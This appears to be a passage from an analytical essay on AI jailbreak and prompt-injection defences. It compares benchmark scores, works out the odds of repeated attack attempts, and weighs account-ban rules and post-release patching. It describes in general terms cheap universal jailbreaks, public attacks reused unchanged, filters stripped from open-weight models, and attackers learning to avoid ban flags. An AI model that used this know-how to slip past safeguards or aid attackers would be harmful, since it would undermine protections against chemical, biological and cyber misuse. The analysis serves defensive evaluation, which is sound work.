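On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human testers 100% of the time. The human figure pools the efforts of many people. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The comparison therefore shows that automated attacks miss weaknesses, but not that a typical person attacks better than a program.

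These results are lower bounds on exploitability. If only safety counts, refusing everything guarantees a perfect score, so MetaSecAlign's exploitability on this benchmark is at least 0.96. MetaSecAlign is therefore not minimax-optimal, though a better defence may exist.

### An attacker that remembers and a defender that forgets

Most of the attacks in the table adapt from one attempt to the next and then deliver a single piece of text. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) tests adaptation over a series of messages. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an AI agent for up to 15 rounds. The attacker reads each response and can change its approach, while the defender treats every message as a new interaction. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted and, depending on the defender, 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds.

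Repetition alone could explain much of this increase. If each round succeeds independently with a probability of 0.6%, an attacker has an 8.6% chance of at least one success in 15 rounds. At 1.4% per round, the chance is 19%. Both per-round probabilities are close to the success rates for a single opening message. Measuring what the attacker gains from reading the replies would require a comparison with an attacker that sends 15 different openings without seeing any reply.

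Test results also depend on the choice of attacker. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker. A developer who tests with only one model, even a persistent one, can therefore miss more than half of the attacks that three would find.

Models with similar average attack success rates differed widely in individual scenarios. The overall rate was 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. In one scenario, though, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Each scenario figure seems to rest on about 15 runs, so they are imprecise, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure is 36%. For an attacker who can choose the scenario, or a developer who wants a worst-case guarantee, the relevant figure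 is the 60% rather than the 8.3%. The safety ranking of the defenders also varied between scenarios. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was only 0.21.

All the defenders in this benchmark are memoryless by design. La Malfa and colleagues proved that a memoryless defender sometimes has to choose between safety and usefulness, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much memory would have helped.

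### What the latest scores count

Several organisations now publish safety scores for released models, and these scores measure different things.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. It covers 54 models and uses both single-turn and multi-turn attacks to request help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. The attacks were written by people in public competitions, but not necessarily for the model being tested. An attacker who studied that model might succeed more often.

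The competitions calculate success rates differently, counting every message from a user as an attempt. In a twelve-day contest in November 2026, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A multi-turn attack may use ten messages to obtain one forbidden answer, so the rate per message can be much lower than the rate per conversation.

*Toward a safer future*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index in December 2026 that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. But the combined score can't be read as an attack success rate. If, for illustration, refusals made up three quarters of an arithmetic average, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and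 answered 80% of harmless ones would score 93.5. A model that refused 92% and answered 98% would get the same score, even though it would comply with harmful requests four times as often.

The index includes a test that uses common adversarial techniques, and Artificial Analysis plans to use more sophisticated ones in later versions. The current version therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who adapts to a particular model.

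FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with a toolkit it built, which automatically combines known attack techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

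| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The cost of an attack is more useful than its success rate for deciding whether a defence deters attackers who weigh costs against gains. But the figures are based on a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit, and expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. A small group could afford even $14,000, so a bound at that level is far from showing that a defence meets the cryptographic standard that Nasr and colleagues propose.

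Some released models fail even when the attacker does not adapt. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It blocked every direct harmful request, but three attacks succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain. The attacks took 15 to 150 minutes of human effort, and the quickest was a public attack on the model's predecessor, reused unchanged. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that another Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under one fixed attack.

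None of these rates measures how much harm a successful attack makes possible. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that obtains one vague paragraph would then no longer count the same as one that works on every request in a domain.

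### Fifty attempts at 1.4% each

A low success rate per attempt protects a model only if attackers make few attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰ = 51%. The table applies this formula to the latest scores from Gray Swan.

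| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 independent attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

To keep an attacker's overall chance of success below 1% over 50 attempts, a developer would need a success rate of about 0.02% per attempt, roughly one seventieth of GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical score.

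Attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's success. Suppose that half of all attack goals succeed with probability 2.8% on each attempt and the other half never succeed, so the average is still 1.4%. After 50 attempts, 76% of the first half will have succeeded, which is 38% of all goals instead of 51%. In the extreme case, 1.4% of goals succeed on the first attempt and the rest never do, so the total stays at 1.4%. Whenever the chance of success differs between goals but stays constant across attempts, the formula overstates the average attacker's success. It can still understate the success of an attacker who is free to pick the easier goals.

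Learning from failed attempts raises an attacker's chance of success. If the chance starts at 1.4% per attempt and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the attacker has an 86% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. Finding a universal jailbreak raises the chance much more, to an average of at least three in four for later requests.

The November competition suggests that attackers' success is very uneven. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. If every message had the same independent chance, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. But only 1,179 participants (26%) had any, and they averaged 133 each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but participants averaged over 1,200 messages each, so differences in skill, or in the models and goals people chose,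 probably matter too.

### Accounts that remember

The retry formula assumes that the defender lets the attacker continue after every failure. A defender that keeps a record for each account can stop the sequence. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1.4%, and the defender flags 10% of failed attempts and closes the account at the first flag. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.014 and loses the account with probability 0.986 × 0.1 = 0.0986. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

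0.014 / (0.014 + 0.0986) = 12%

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Without bans, the chance approaches 100%.

If a defender bans users at the first flag and wrongly flags one honest message in a thousand, it bans almost 10% of honest users within their first 100 messages. Waiting for a third flag nearly eliminates these mistaken bans but gives attackers more time.

| Rule | Attacker succeeds before the ban | Honest user banned within 100 messages |
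|---|---|---|
| Ban at the first flag | 12% | 9.5% |
| Ban at the third flag | 33% | 0.015% |
| Never ban | Approaches 100% | 0% |

New accounts undo much of the benefit. An attacker with five accounts that the defender can't connect succeeds 49% of the time under the first rule, the same rate as an attacker with one account under a rule that bans at the fifth flag. Linking accounts therefore helps this defender as much as a stricter ban does, and it leads to more bans of honest users only if the defender links the wrong accounts.

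The calculation also treats flags as independent, but an attacker who works out what triggers them can avoid them, just as the burglar in the earlier example switched from detailed requests to vague ones. A defence that counts flags is still a fixed strategy, and it is stationary if the state includes the account's flag count as well as the transcript.

### Defences that change after release

Developers also respond to attacks by changing the defence. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages and act on them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before committing to an attack, the attacking model can try it in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see. When the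 attacking model finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent. OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users in December 2025.

The internal attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how much the loop helps. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

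Suppose a developer running such a loop has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness each week, outside attackers have a 10% chance, and a tie counts as a win for the attackers. The attackers find it first with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3 − 0.03) = 27%. If there are ten such weaknesses and the searches are independent, the attackers find at least one of them first with probability 96%. Faster patching would limit how long attackers can use a weakness they find first, but it can't prevent the first use.

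Repairing a weakness before release avoids this problem, but only if testers find the weakness in time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its biological filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one test. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied updated variants that refused every request in that test, even without the filters. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. Variants with all their filters switched on had refused the same requests throughout, so the repair strengthened a second layer of the defence. Passing the test that exposed the weakness is weaker evidence for the repair than surviving a new attack would be.

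A developer can also postpone the release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that one leading lab delayed a model launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. In the game, this delays the developer's commitment, and attackers among the public can't study the new defence until it is released.

Struppek and colleagues point out that once developers publish an open-weight model, nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a single shared jailbreak works indefinitely. They can publish a better version, but attackers may keep using the old one. DeepSeek released a later version of V4 Pro and paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), whose findings it had no power to revise or veto. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the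 evaluation found gains but that attackers can still bypass the safeguards.

A downloaded model's defence is fixed, so the attacker faces the one-player decision problem described earlier. The attacker can also remove any separate filters, which is why Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without them.

### Is an update rule a fixed strategy?

A defence that is updated over time can formally be treated as a fixed one. Suppose a developer decides in advance how each future report and detected attack will change the defence. If the state includes the current version and the record of past attacks, this plan is a single stationary strategy on that larger state. The question of an optimal fixed defence then becomes one about the best update rule.

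A fixed update rule can be worse than never updating. In the earlier game with defences T and B, suppose a developer starts with T and, after each attack, switches to the best reply to it. An attacker who knows this rule always sends R against T and L against B. The defender's payoffs then alternate between −1 and 0 and average −1/2, whereas always playing B would guarantee 0. Training a real model only against the latest attacks carries the same risk.

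The fixed mixture of T and B already guarantees the game's value of 1/2, and no update rule can guarantee a higher average. A developer who can calculate the optimal defence therefore can't improve this guarantee by updating. Updating helps developers who can't calculate it, which includes everyone who releases a chatbot, and developers whose attackers make mistakes they can exploit.

Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem applies to updates only if the state is enlarged, the set of possible versions and records is finite, and both sides can see the state. Developers don't notice every successful attack, and an attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Attackers may not know when a filter has changed. The developer's strategy may also be impossible to write down, because engineers invent new safeguards in response to attacks they didn't foresee, and a worst-case guarantee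 requires a rule that covers those attacks in advance.

Whether the update rule is optimal also depends on the payoff. If a model has 100 weaknesses and attackers exploit each one once before the developer permanently repairs it, the long-run average harm is zero. The rule is therefore optimal when the payoff is long-run average harm and only safety counts. It fails completely under a payoff that penalises any harmful reply, which is closer to what the developer cares about when a password has leaked or someone has already copied dangerous instructions.
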